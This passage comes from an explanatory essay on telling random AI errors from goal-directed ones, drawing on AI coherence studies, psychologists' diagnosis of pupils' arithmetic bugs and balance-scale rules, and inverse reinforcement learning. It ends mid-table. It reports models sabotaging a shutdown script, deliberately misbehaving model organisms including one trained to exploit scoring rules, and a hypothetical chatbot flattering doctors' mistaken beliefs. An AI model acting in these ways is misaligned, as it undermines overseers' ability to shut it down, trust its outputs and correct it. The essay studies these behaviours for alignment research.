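Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions that call for long reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting each model's attempts at its median reasoning length for that question. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much weaker than that of natural variation in length.

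The within-question comparison does not show that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a long argument can plausibly justify more of the options than a short one. If so, the extra variation in answers would come from the question, regardless of the model.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, it tended to rise with model size, though the trend was noisy. As models grew, bias fell at about the same rate at every difficulty, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster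 than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in ways "that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". They expect such failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steps in a plan. If they are right, many errors on long tasks will be weak evidence of what a system optimizes.

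But this conclusion applies to training that rewards the right thing. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what its designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, where the answer keys and software checks were sound. They worry that if the training objective is flawed, the second part would come to dominate as models improve. RLHF has such a flaw because it rewards predicted approval. In their revised blog post, they argue that their results make research on such flaws relatively more important.

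### Ambiguity and indifference

Even a system with a stable objective can give varying answers. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points to two causes, ambiguity and indifference.

If a question has several reasonable readings, a model may settle on a different one each time. In one experiment, researchers told models to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. This resistance largely disappeared in a later study whose prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) likewise treats unclear instructions as a source of unreliable results, separate from randomness in the model and its environment.

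One group of researchers made models choose which country's citizens to save, and estimated how strongly the models valued each country's citizens. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Some of the variation in the original choices may have come from indifference, since the model had to name a country even if it had no preference.

A system that optimizes for approval can make seemingly random errors when it lacks information about what its overseer believes. Suppose the antibiotic chatbot has to infer from a doctor's wording whether the doctor knows the 2019 review. It may give the 2011 verdict in half of its attempts and the 2019 conclusion in the rest. These answers would look random even though the chatbot was optimizing for the doctor's approval every time. If an observer told the chatbot what the doctor believed, its answers would become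 consistent.

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions that neither cause could easily explain. The questions were short and clear, and either the stakes were high or the desirable answer was obvious. One asks whether a person who has had four beers in two hours can drive home. They put each question to each model 20 times and let the model reason and answer in its own words, so a model that found a question unclear could say so every time and still count as consistent. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the 20 answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The score for a question is the entropy

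H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of positions. That number is 1 if all the answers agree, 2 if they split evenly between two positions, and about 1.2 if 19 answers agree and one does not.

The 16 mainstream OpenAI and Anthropic models, which ranged from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06 effective positions per question. Individual models took a single position in all 20 answers on 71% to 94% of questions. So these models seldom contradict themselves when a question is clear and the answer matters. However, the test is deliberately lenient. Graham and colleagues note that a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent, and that their choice of clear-cut questions may favour models that learned those answers in training.

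Models further trained on narrow data did much worse. Graham and colleagues used versions of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had designed as examples of misbehaving AI. One, trained on answers containing insecure code, averaged about 2.4 effective positions and gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. Another was trained on individually harmless facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often answered as Hitler when asked who it was, but it was equally likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" A fixed persona does not explain that, and the model seems to have learned to bring up Hitler in any context.

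Researchers use deliberately altered models, called model organisms, to check methods for detecting objectives, including tests of what a model believes about its grader. They usually report how often a model organism misbehaves. A rate of 30% could come from a steady objective that leads to bad behaviour on some questions, or from a model that adopts a different persona in each conversation. *Your model organisms might be fried*, a LessWrong post, reports that existing model organisms have less coherent preferences than the models they came from.

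Lost ability may explain part of the gap. The insecure-code model scored 16 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a school mathematics test, and a model trained to exploit scoring rules scored 20 points lower. Other models lost almost no mathematical ability and still contradicted themselves. Mixing an equal number of ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in two other models that had learned politically slanted economics.

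### Separating scatter from responses to a cue

Whether an error counts as random depends on what the observer holds fixed. Suppose the antibiotic chatbot repeats the 2011 verdict in all 20 conversations with a doctor who believes it, and gives the 2019 conclusion in all 20 with a doctor who doesn't. The 40 answers split evenly, so they look random when pooled, but an observer who knows which doctor is asking can predict every one.

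Graham and colleagues measured this difference with 20 factual questions, each asked neutrally and with two irrelevant cues added. One asked whether sugar makes children hyperactive, and the cue was that a paediatrician, or a random blog, had said so. They divided the total spread of the answers, H, into two parts:

H = directed part + undirected part.

The undirected part is the average spread among answers to the same wording, and the directed part is the extra spread that appears when answers to different wordings are combined. In the antibiotics example, H is log 2, or about 0.69, and all of it is directed. In the narrowly trained models that varied appreciably, the undirected part was several times larger than the directed part, so most of their inconsistency was unrelated to the cue. Mainstream models hardly varied, but these were familiar questions with well-known answers. The harder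 medical questions that Christophe and colleagues used did produce large shifts towards the user's opinion.

Errors that a cue in the prompt pushes in a consistent direction are more useful than random ones for telling whether a model is optimizing for approval or for truth, provided the cue concerns what the overseer believes. *The Hot Mess of AI* does not separate the two kinds. On GPQA and MMLU, it collected answers to each question using ten different sets of worked examples, so if one set reliably pushed a model towards a particular wrong option, the analysis would count the resulting errors as variance, along with the random ones.

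### The model that is right eight times in nine

Graham and colleagues also object to the error-incoherence measure itself. They used the released code from *The Hot Mess of AI* to score invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question. A set with eight right answers and one wrong answer scored 1.000, the maximum. A set with the same wrong answer eight times and one right answer scored 0.125. A set with each option chosen three times, as guessing would produce on average, scored 0.940, so the measure rated it as more coherent than the set that was nearly all right.

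The reason lies in how the main version averages the answers. It uses a geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities together instead of adding them. Each answer gives almost zero probability to the options it did not choose, and multiplying by numbers close to zero leaves nearly all the weight on the most common answer. If p_correct is the share of answers that are correct and p_usual is the share that match the model's most common answer, then approximately

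error ∝ 1 − p_correct, bias² ∝ p_usual − p_correct, variance ∝ 1 − p_usual.

For the model that is right eight times in nine, p_correct and p_usual are both 8/9. The bias is zero, so the variance equals the error and the ratio of variance to error is 1. For the model that is wrong eight times in nine, p_correct is 1/9 and p_usual is 8/9. The variance is proportional to 1/9 and the error to 8/9, so the ratio is 1/8.

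The geometric mean exaggerates the contrast only slightly. With the squared distances from the earlier example, both models have the same variance, about 0.198, because each departs from its usual answer once in nine attempts. The ratio of variance to total error is still 0.89 for the mostly correct model and 0.11 for the mostly wrong one, because the first has much less total error.

This affects comparisons between models. Over a set of questions, the ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one, divided by the number that are wrong. For example, a weak and a strong model might each answer ten questions nine times. The weak model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and answers each of the others correctly seven times in nine. It departs from its usual answer 10 times and is wrong 55 times, so its ratio is 0.18. The strong model always answers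 the first five correctly and answers each of the others correctly eight times in nine. It departs from its usual answer 5 times and is wrong 5 times, so its ratio is 1. The strong model departs from its usual answer half as often, but its ratio is more than five times as high.

Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the reported rise with model size. They reanalysed data from three model families, using the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions for each. Error-incoherence was higher in the largest model than in the smallest for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. But four other measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families, including how often two answers to the same question disagreed and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. The same held on GPQA.

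This objection applies less to the finding about reasoning length. In the within-question comparison, short and long attempts were about equally accurate, so a change in the number of wrong answers can't explain much of the difference.

Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Graham and colleagues, but they had answered a related criticism in February 2026. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM pointed out that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent. He also objected that bias caused by lack of ability is not evidence of a model's aims. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepted the point about the broken model and stressed that the measure describes the makeup of errors, not their number. Another co-author said that "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency"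 as more precise.

Sohl-Dickstein also defended the results on model size, noting that error-incoherence or a similar measure rose with intelligence in two of three settings. One was the small networks. The other was a survey in which one group of people ranked 60 entities, including animals and companies, by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. The third setting, the only one that tested language models of different sizes, gave the mixed result. The revised blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent.

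The measure helps in inferring aims because it separates occasional errors from consistent ones. An occasional error by a model that is usually correct is weak evidence about its objective, whereas a wrong answer given eight times in nine needs an explanation. But a high score doesn't show that a model lacks a stable objective, because a model that is right eight times in nine might consistently aim for the truth and sometimes miscalculate.

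### Consistent errors without an aim

A recurring wrong answer needs an explanation, but the explanation may not be an objective the system is optimizing. *SWE-NFI* tested coding agents on improving qualities of software other than its basic functions. One agent, built on GPT-4.1, had no variance in its results because it scored 0.0 in all five runs.

Agents can also be consistently wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs of agents built on four models. Overall, more consistent agents were correct more often. On hard tasks the relationship reversed: of 61 cases in which a model took at most two different sequences of actions, an automatic check marked 52 as wrong. Some of these were scoring mistakes, but about 70% of the cases the researchers examined were real errors that the agent had confidently committed to. A misconception learned from outdated sources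 would also recur in every sample.

More samples of the same question cannot separate these explanations. They give a more precise estimate of how often the chatbot repeats the doctor's mistake, but 1,000 repetitions could still come from one false belief. (Methods that assume noisy-rational choice, in which an agent picks better options more often but not always, do extract information from how often each option appears.)

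An objective should also lead to related errors on different questions. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent can be consistent within one task and still lack a coherent strategy across tasks. If the chatbot agreed with doctors' mistakes about antibiotics but corrected them about blood pressure and vaccines, a false belief about antibiotics would explain its errors better than an objective of winning approval would. If it agreed with a different mistake in each field but answered all the questions correctly when nobody offered an opinion, its errors would be much harder to explain as ignorance.

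## How psychologists diagnose a person's method from wrong answers

Teachers also have to work out whether errors on different questions have a common cause. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy who added by a consistent but wrong rule, while his teacher believed for much of a school year that his arithmetic errors were random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. In 923 + 481 the columns add up, from the right, to 4, 10 and 13, so he wrote 4, 1 and 1, which gave 114. The same rule gave him 28,991 for 27,493 + 1,509. He got easy sums such as 17 + 8 right, possibly by counting on his fingers, which hid the pattern. On a word problem he chose the correct sum but added it in his usual way. The teacher saw only the wrong result and decided that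 he had trouble with word problems too.

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, presented a computer system meant to explain why a pupil makes a mistake. They called a faulty step in an otherwise sound procedure a bug. The 1977 version of the system divides a skill such as subtraction into small steps and stores a correct version and some faulty versions of each. It then tries different faulty versions on the pupil's problems, looking for a combination that reproduces the pupil's answers.

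### One faulty rule, several wrong answers

VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, gives the work of a pupil with a bug called Borrow-Across-Zero. Four of the problems are enough to see it:

| Problem | Correct answer | Pupil's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 702 − 11 | 691 | 691 |
| 306 − 138 | 168 | 78 |
| 3,005 − 28 | 2,977 | 1,087 |
| 7,002 − 239 | 6,763 | 4,873 |

In 306 − 138, the pupil cannot take 8 from 6 and needs to borrow. The next digit is 0, so the pupil borrows from the hundreds, changing the 3 to a 2. The correct procedure also changes the 0 to a 9, but this pupil leaves it alone. The units column gives 16 − 8 = 8. The tens column is then 0 − 3, so the pupil borrows from the hundreds again and gets 10 − 3 = 7. That leaves 1 − 1 in the hundreds, and the answer is 78.

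A teacher who looked only at which problems the pupil got wrong might conclude that the pupil had trouble borrowing from zero. That description predicts that the pupil will get 305 − 117 wrong and 315 − 117 right. The bug predicts the same results, and also that the wrong answer will be 98.

A pupil's specific wrong answer is much stronger evidence of their method than the fact that they got the problem wrong. As an invented example, suppose a careless pupil gets problems like 306 − 138 wrong half the time but writes 78 in only 2% of attempts, while a pupil with the bug writes 78 in 95% of attempts. Learning that the answer was wrong then roughly doubles the odds that the pupil has the bug, while learning that it was 78 multiplies them by nearly 48.

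In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) credited a pupil with a bug only if the bug generated all of the pupil's answers on a test. They distinguished bugs from slips, which are unintended errors such as writing 7 − 3 = 5. By 1983, an automated analysis of thousands of pupils' work had found 76 subtraction bugs.

### Siegler's balance scale

The developmental psychologist Robert Siegler used wrong answers to study reasoning in *Three aspects of cognitive development* (1976). The task uses a balance with pegs at equal intervals along each arm. An experimenter puts weights on one peg on each side, and the child predicts whether the left side will go down, the right side will go down, or the scale will balance. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights by the distance from the centre on each side and compare the products. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale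 Task Revisited*, describe the four rules that Siegler thought children might use:

- Rule I: compare only the number of weights.
- Rule II: compare the weights, and look at distance only if the weights are equal.
- Rule III: consider both, but guess when one side has more weight and the other has more distance.
- Rule IV: multiply weight by distance and compare.

Other researchers later proposed an addition rule, in which a child adds the weight and distance on each side and picks the side with the larger sum. The table gives the percentage of correct answers each rule predicts. The examples are invented. "3 on peg 2" means three weights on the second peg from the centre.

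| Problem type | Left side; right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Addition rule | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 on peg 2; 3 on peg 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 4 on peg 2; 2 on peg 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 3 on peg 1; 3 on peg 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight (heavier side falls) | 3 on peg 2; 1 on peg 5 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
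| Conflict-distance (side with more distance falls) | 5 on peg 1; 2 on peg 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| Conflict-balance (scale balances) | 1 on peg 4; 2 on peg 2 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 100 |

The 33% figure comes from guessing among three answers. The addition rule gets the conflict examples wrong, but it gets other conflict problems right, such as three weights on peg 2 against two on peg 3.

On conflict-weight problems, the simpler rules do better than the more advanced ones. In the example, the left side falls because 3 × 2 = 6 is more than 1 × 5 = 5. A child who looks only at weight gets this right. A child who knows that distance also matters but can't yet combine it with weight has to guess. A child who adds weight and distance gets 5 for the left and 6 for the right, and picks the wrong side. So a child who moves from Rule II to Rule III should get worse at these problems, even though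 they understand balances better.

Total scores would hide most of this. On a test with one problem of each type, a child using Rule I and a child using the addition rule would each get three right. Rule II gives four, and Rule III gives four on average. Even a record of which problems each child missed can leave out differences between their wrong answers. In the conflict-balance example, a child using Rule II and a child using the addition rule both get it wrong, but the Rule II child predicts that the right side will fall, because it has more weights, and the other child predicts that the left side will.

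### Choosing problems that separate the rules

The table also shows how to design a test. A problem helps to identify a child's rule only if the candidate rules predict different answers to it. Twenty weight problems would be useless, because every rule predicts a perfect score. Two well-chosen problems can separate all the rules that give definite answers:

| Rule | Prediction for the distance example | Prediction for the conflict-balance example |
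|---|---|---|
| Rule I | Balance | Right side falls |
| Rule II | Right side falls | Right side falls |
| Addition rule | Right side falls | Left side falls |
| Rule IV | Right side falls | Balance |

Identifying Rule III requires more problems, because someone who guesses can match any other rule by luck. The chance that a guesser matches Rule II on five conflict problems in a row is 1 in 243.

People find it hard to choose such problems. Brown and colleagues turned their system into a game called BUGGY, in which teachers set sums for a simulated pupil and tried to find its bug. One team saw the example 17 + 5 = 13, tried similar sums such as 18 + 6, and decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit within each column. On that theory 21 + 39 should give 51, but the simulated pupil answered 15. The team then tried a wider range of sums and found that 51 + 1,707 gave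 21. A pupil who adds up every digit would give all of these answers. The team's early sums could not have revealed this because both rules give the same answers to them.

A badly chosen set of problems can also cause a bug. Some pupils always borrow from the leftmost column, so they get 166 instead of 256 for 365 − 109. In a sample of 375 pupils with bugs, six had this one. VanLehn traces it to textbooks, which introduce borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19. In those problems the leftmost column is also the one next to the units, so a pupil who learns from examples can't tell whether the rule is to borrow from the leftmost column or the adjacent one. The agent trained in mazes where every door was red had similarly ambiguous examples.

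Test designers can also write the wrong options of a multiple-choice question so that each reflects a different kind of mistake. Spinoso, Benassi and colleagues (2026), in *Error patterns on a computerized version of Raven's progressive matrices*, gave 160 people aged 7 to 19 a test in which they chose the missing piece of a visual pattern. Some wrong options repeated a neighbouring piece, others followed a mistaken rule, and others were nearly right. The types of error participants made helped to distinguish those with different learning disorders from one another and from those with none.

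### Allowing for slips and guesses

Siegler's method assigns each child to the rule that best matches their answers and tolerates some mismatches. Hofman and colleagues point out that it has no statistical account of chance errors, so it cannot test whether the best match is a good one. One of the simplest models that does include chance errors is the DINA model, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It requires a grid that records which skills each question needs. Write αᵢₖ = 1 if pupil i has skill k and 0 if not, and qⱼₖ = 1 if question j needs skill k and 0 if not. Then

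ηᵢⱼ = Πₖ αᵢₖ^qⱼₖ

equals 1 if the pupil has every skill that the question needs, and 0 if even one is missing. (The convention is that 0⁰ = 1, so skills that the question doesn't need have no effect.) The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = (1 − sⱼ)^ηᵢⱼ × gⱼ^(1 − ηᵢⱼ).

Here sⱼ is the slip parameter, the chance that a pupil with all the required skills still gets question j wrong, and gⱼ is the guess parameter, the chance that a pupil who lacks a required skill gets it right anyway. If s is 0.1 and g is 0.2, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the pupil has the skills by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a wrong answer divides them by 8. Two correct answers and one wrong one therefore give a Bayes factor of about 2.5 in favour of the pupil having the skills.

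*Cognitive diagnosis and algorithmic cultural analysis of fourth-grade Yi students' mathematical skills* (Zhang, Ye and Shi, 2023) applied the model to 273 pupils in rural Sichuan, using 36 questions and ten arithmetic skills. One pupil appeared to have all the skills except the two that involved dividing whole numbers. A teacher could see from this what to work on, which a mark out of 36 would not show.

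Used this way, the model records only whether each answer was right, which discards the digits that made bug analysis powerful. An observer could use those digits by recording instead whether each answer is the one a particular bug predicts. The slip parameter would then be the chance that a pupil with the bug gives a different answer, and the guess parameter would be the chance that a pupil without the bug gives the predicted answer by accident. In the invented example of the chatbot and its mistaken reviewer, the approval-aimed system had a slip rate of 20% and the truth-aimed system had a guess rate of 10%.

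The DINA model also assumes that a pupil's skills stay the same throughout the test. *Uncovering Latent Cognitive, Metacognitive, and Neural Bases of Problem-Solving Deficits in Children* (Lasnick, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates which strategy a child used on each trial. Children aged 8 to 10 saw sums such as 5 + 3 = 7 and judged whether they were correct. The model allows three strategies: remembering the answer, counting up from the larger number, and splitting a number to make the sum easier (3 + 8 becomes 2 + 8 + 1). It assumes that, under each strategy, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the child answers. Counting time increases with the size of the smaller number, and splitting time increases with the number of steps, so the model predicts a different combination of speed and accuracy for each strategy on each sum. Comparing these predictions with the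 child's answer and response time gives the probability that the child used each strategy.

Of the 63 children in this analysis, 27 had dyscalculia, a persistent difficulty with arithmetic. They carried out all three strategies less efficiently than the other children, took longer to switch strategies, and were less good at choosing the best one. The model assumes that every child tries memory first and then uses one of these three strategies, so it would still divide the probability among the three for a child who was doing something else.

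### Where the diagnosis goes wrong

Bugs are often unstable. VanLehn reports that they can appear and disappear over short periods without any teaching in between, sometimes in the middle of a test, and that one bug may replace another. Brown and VanLehn argue that a pupil who has missed part of a procedure gets stuck and improvises. A pupil who never learned to borrow across a zero, but knows that 1 can't be taken from 0, might skip that step on one problem and go back and try another method on the next. The wrong answers change while the gap in knowledge stays the same. The theory predicted this switching before researchers had observed it.

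Repeated testing can show that a pupil's answers keep coming from a short list of improvisations, all of which start at the same missing step. A teacher who relies on a single test may treat a bug that will be gone by next week.

A harder problem is that different methods can produce identical answers. Some children may solve conflict problems on the balance scale by imagining that they slide the heavier pile outwards until it is as far from the centre as the other pile, removing one weight for each peg it moves. Suppose the heavier pile has w₁ weights at distance d₁, and the other has w₂ weights at distance d₂. After the slide, the child compares w₁ − (d₂ − d₁) with w₂. The heavier pile wins if

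w₁ − (d₂ − d₁) > w₂, which is the same as w₁ + d₁ > w₂ + d₂.

This is exactly the addition rule. The two methods give the same answer to every such problem, so no choice or repetition of problems could distinguish them by answers alone.

Response times can help distinguish a child who slides weights from one who adds. Sliding should take longer when the piles are further apart, whereas adding has no obvious reason to. *What response times tell of children's behavior on the balance scale task* (2003) analysed the times of 191 people aged 6 to 22 and found evidence for sliding and against addition. It also confirmed a surprising prediction from Siegler's rules, that young adults would be slower than children on some problems, which makes sense if the adults multiply while the children only compare weights. People also took longer when they applied their rules inconsistently, so a slow answer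 may mean that the person has no settled method for that problem.

Response times don't settle every case of this kind. VanLehn describes two procedures for borrowing across several zeros, one that calls itself and one that moves left and then right along the columns. Both produce the same written steps in the same order, so he chooses between them with an argument about how pupils learn from lessons. Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, raise the more basic doubt that a child whose answers fit a rule may not be following one. Their artificial neural network moves from Rule I to Rule II behaviour on the balance scale by gradually adjusting the strengths of many connections.

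Hofman and colleagues tested this possibility. Children who follow a rule should do equally well on all problems of the same type, while children who weigh up the two sides should do better when the difference between the products is large. Separate rules better explained the answers of 779 children who took the test on paper. For children who played an online version with a time limit, feedback and rewards, a mixture in which larger differences made problems easier was the better explanation. None of the four groups of online players closely matched Rule I, Rule II or Rule IV.

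The rule a person actually uses may also be missing from the list of candidates. *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding* sorted children by their pattern of answers but could not match 22% of them to any proposed strategy, and another 14% answered without any clear pattern. The unmatched children averaged 60.5%, almost the same as the 61.9% of a group with a recognisable strategy, so average scores alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

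A test's format can hide the rule a person is using. The usual balance beam task offers only three answers, all physically possible. Filion and Sirois (2021), in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, instead asked children to predict separately what each arm would do. Nine of the 20 children aged 4 and 5 made at least one impossible prediction, most often that both arms would go down. On the usual task, these children would have been classified as guessing or as using one of the listed rules.

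More testing of the same kind would not have revealed this, although a child who answers consistently but fits no rule gives the observer a reason to look for another one. Open-ended questions are more useful. Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well asked 22 university students to explain each of their predictions on a balance problem, and found that many reasoned from examples they had already seen, a method that is not on Siegler's list.

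### A method is not a goal

Psychologists mostly use these techniques to infer how a person works out an answer, and they assume the person is trying to get it right. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, never has to borrow, and answers 15,300 − 9,522 with 14,222. A pupil who can borrow but wants to finish early might write the same answer. A teacher could tell them apart by offering a reward for correct answers, since only the hurried pupil could improve at once.

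The online balance game raises the same difficulty. It rewarded children more for fast correct answers, and they responded differently from children who took the test on paper. The online players may have understood the balance differently, or they may have accepted more errors to answer faster. They were also younger on average and had practised more, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

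Bug analysis might likewise show that the antibiotic chatbot repeats whatever verdict the doctor states. This would reveal its method but not its goal, because the chatbot could be either flattering the doctor or deferring to an expert. Inferring the goal requires a model of the mistakes an agent with each goal would make.

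## Inferring goals from behaviour with a model of mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates an agent's goal from its behaviour, using a list of candidate goals and a model of the mistakes the agent makes in pursuing them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two uses of IRL. Engineers who want a machine to copy an expert driver can accept any reward that produces good driving, but an observer who wants to know what the driver cares about needs the true reward.

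### States, actions and candidate rewards

IRL describes the world as a set of states, which are the situations an agent can be in, and a set of actions. Each action leads to other states with certain probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90% of the same reward now.

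For the antibiotic chatbot, a state is the question together with what the doctor believes, and the actions are the 2011 and 2019 verdicts. One candidate reward gives 1 point for an answer the doctor likes, and another gives 1 point for the correct answer. The observer assigns each candidate a starting probability and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the observer rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This extends the earlier rule for odds to any number of candidates.

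*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, calls the problem ill-posed because many rewards can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so it fits anything a perfectly rational agent might do. The observer also cannot calculate P(behaviour | R) without assuming how an agent with reward R would behave, including what mistakes it would make.

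### Noisy-rational choice

The most common assumption is that the agent usually picks better actions but sometimes slips. In the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model, the chance of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The sum runs over all available actions. β controls how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best. If one of two actions is worth 1 point more than the other, the agent picks the better one 52% of the time when β is 0.1, 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3.

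With two actions, the formula becomes σ(β(Q(a) − Q(b))), the same curve that turns a reward model's scores into predicted choices. It also describes the rates in the invented example of the chatbot and the mistaken reviewer. If a successful answer is worth 1 point, β is about 1.4 for a chatbot that aims for approval and repeats the reviewer's mistake 80% of the time, and about 2.2 for one that aims for truth and is right 90% of the time.

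In this model, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, and each mistake is independent of the previous ones. The probability that an agent with a β of 2.2 would choose the worse of these two actions eight times in ten is less than one in a million. An observer who sees this will therefore conclude that the agent prefers that action and isn't choosing it by mistake.

### Temptation and false beliefs

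*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats departures from the person's goals as random noise might predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

The simulated agents had two kinds of systematic error. Some had false beliefs. Others discounted the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is a constant. Such an agent may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, it switches to the $100. A "naive" agent does not foresee this change, and a "sophisticated" agent does.

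The agents walk through a small town to find a meal. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café. That route passes a donut store, and she ends up eating donuts. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

To illustrate how Alice's choice changes, suppose donuts give her 6 points at once but lose her 4 points one step later, while the café gives her 2 points and then 4 more. Without discounting, donuts are worth 2 points and the café 6. The café is two steps beyond the donut store, and k is 1.

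| Where Alice is | Value of donuts | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps before the donut store | 6/6 − 4/7 ≈ 0.43 | 2/8 + 4/9 ≈ 0.69 |
| At its door | 6/1 − 4/2 = 4 | 2/3 + 4/4 ≈ 1.67 |

Evans and colleagues then estimated an agent's tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise together from its behaviour. They inferred from Alice's walk that she was either very noisy or naive. If she was naive, she must have liked the café more than donuts, because she set off for it, but not by enough to resist the donut store.

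In another test, an agent ate at the donut store on two walks and at the café on one. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and this figure rose when the researchers lowered the prior probability of high noise. They also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% judged that the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak support for the full model because an even split lies within the margin, but it does show that people didn't simply assume the agent preferred the place it visited most often.

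Beth may also have taken the long route because she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it had closed. People asked to explain this walk cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than avoiding temptation, and the model also ranked those two explanations higher. A single walk can't show which explanation is right, but an observer could tell Beth that the noodle shop is closed and then watch which route she takes.

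### Biases as changes to a planning rule

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied a wider range of biases by changing the rule that a perfect planner follows. According to this rule, the value of a situation is what the best available action brings, counting both its immediate reward and the discounted value of the situation it leads to. If an action has several possible outcomes, the planner averages over them. In symbols, this is the Bellman equation:

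V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here s′ is the next state, r is the immediate reward, and "max" picks the best action. A planner starts with a guess for every V and applies the equation repeatedly until the numbers settle. Each bias changes one part of it:

| Part changed | What the agent does | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| max | Favours better actions without always choosing the best | Boltzmann noise |
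| P | Thinks outcomes are more, or less, predictable than they are | Illusion of control, or its reverse |
| P | Thinks good, or bad, outcomes are likelier than they are | Optimism or pessimism |
| r | Compresses large gains and losses, and weighs losses differently | Loss aversion |
| The sum of r and future value | Cares about the best moment instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
| γ, or the number of repetitions | Ignores or undervalues distant rewards | Short-sightedness |
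| γ | Discounts the near future more steeply than the far future | Hyperbolic discounting |

The researchers simulated the agents because they could not check the inference on real people, whose true rewards nobody knows. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each gave a reward at one of four levels, so there were 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate rewards. For each bias, they picked a true reward, generated up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact probability of every candidate. The observer knew the agent's bias and its strength.

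The score for the inference is log loss, −ln P(true reward | behaviour), averaged over many trials. A score of 0 means the observer is certain of the right answer. An observer who gives all 64 candidate rewards equal probability scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

Chan and colleagues found that, given enough behaviour, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more from the biased agent than from a perfectly rational one. They had expected the rational agent to be the easiest to learn from. Optimism helped most, followed by a distorted sense of control, at a setting where the agent treats the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, which is the reverse of the usual illusion of control. The comparison used the best strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse, so a typical biased agent isn't necessarily easier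 to learn from.

### What a short-sighted driver reveals

A driving simulation shows how a bias can help in inferring a goal. A driver wants to merge into the right lane, which has two slower cars in it, while keeping up a target speed. The four candidate rewards differ only in how much weight they give to speed. The driver plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again.

| Planning horizon (steps) | Log loss | Information gained |
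|---|---|---|
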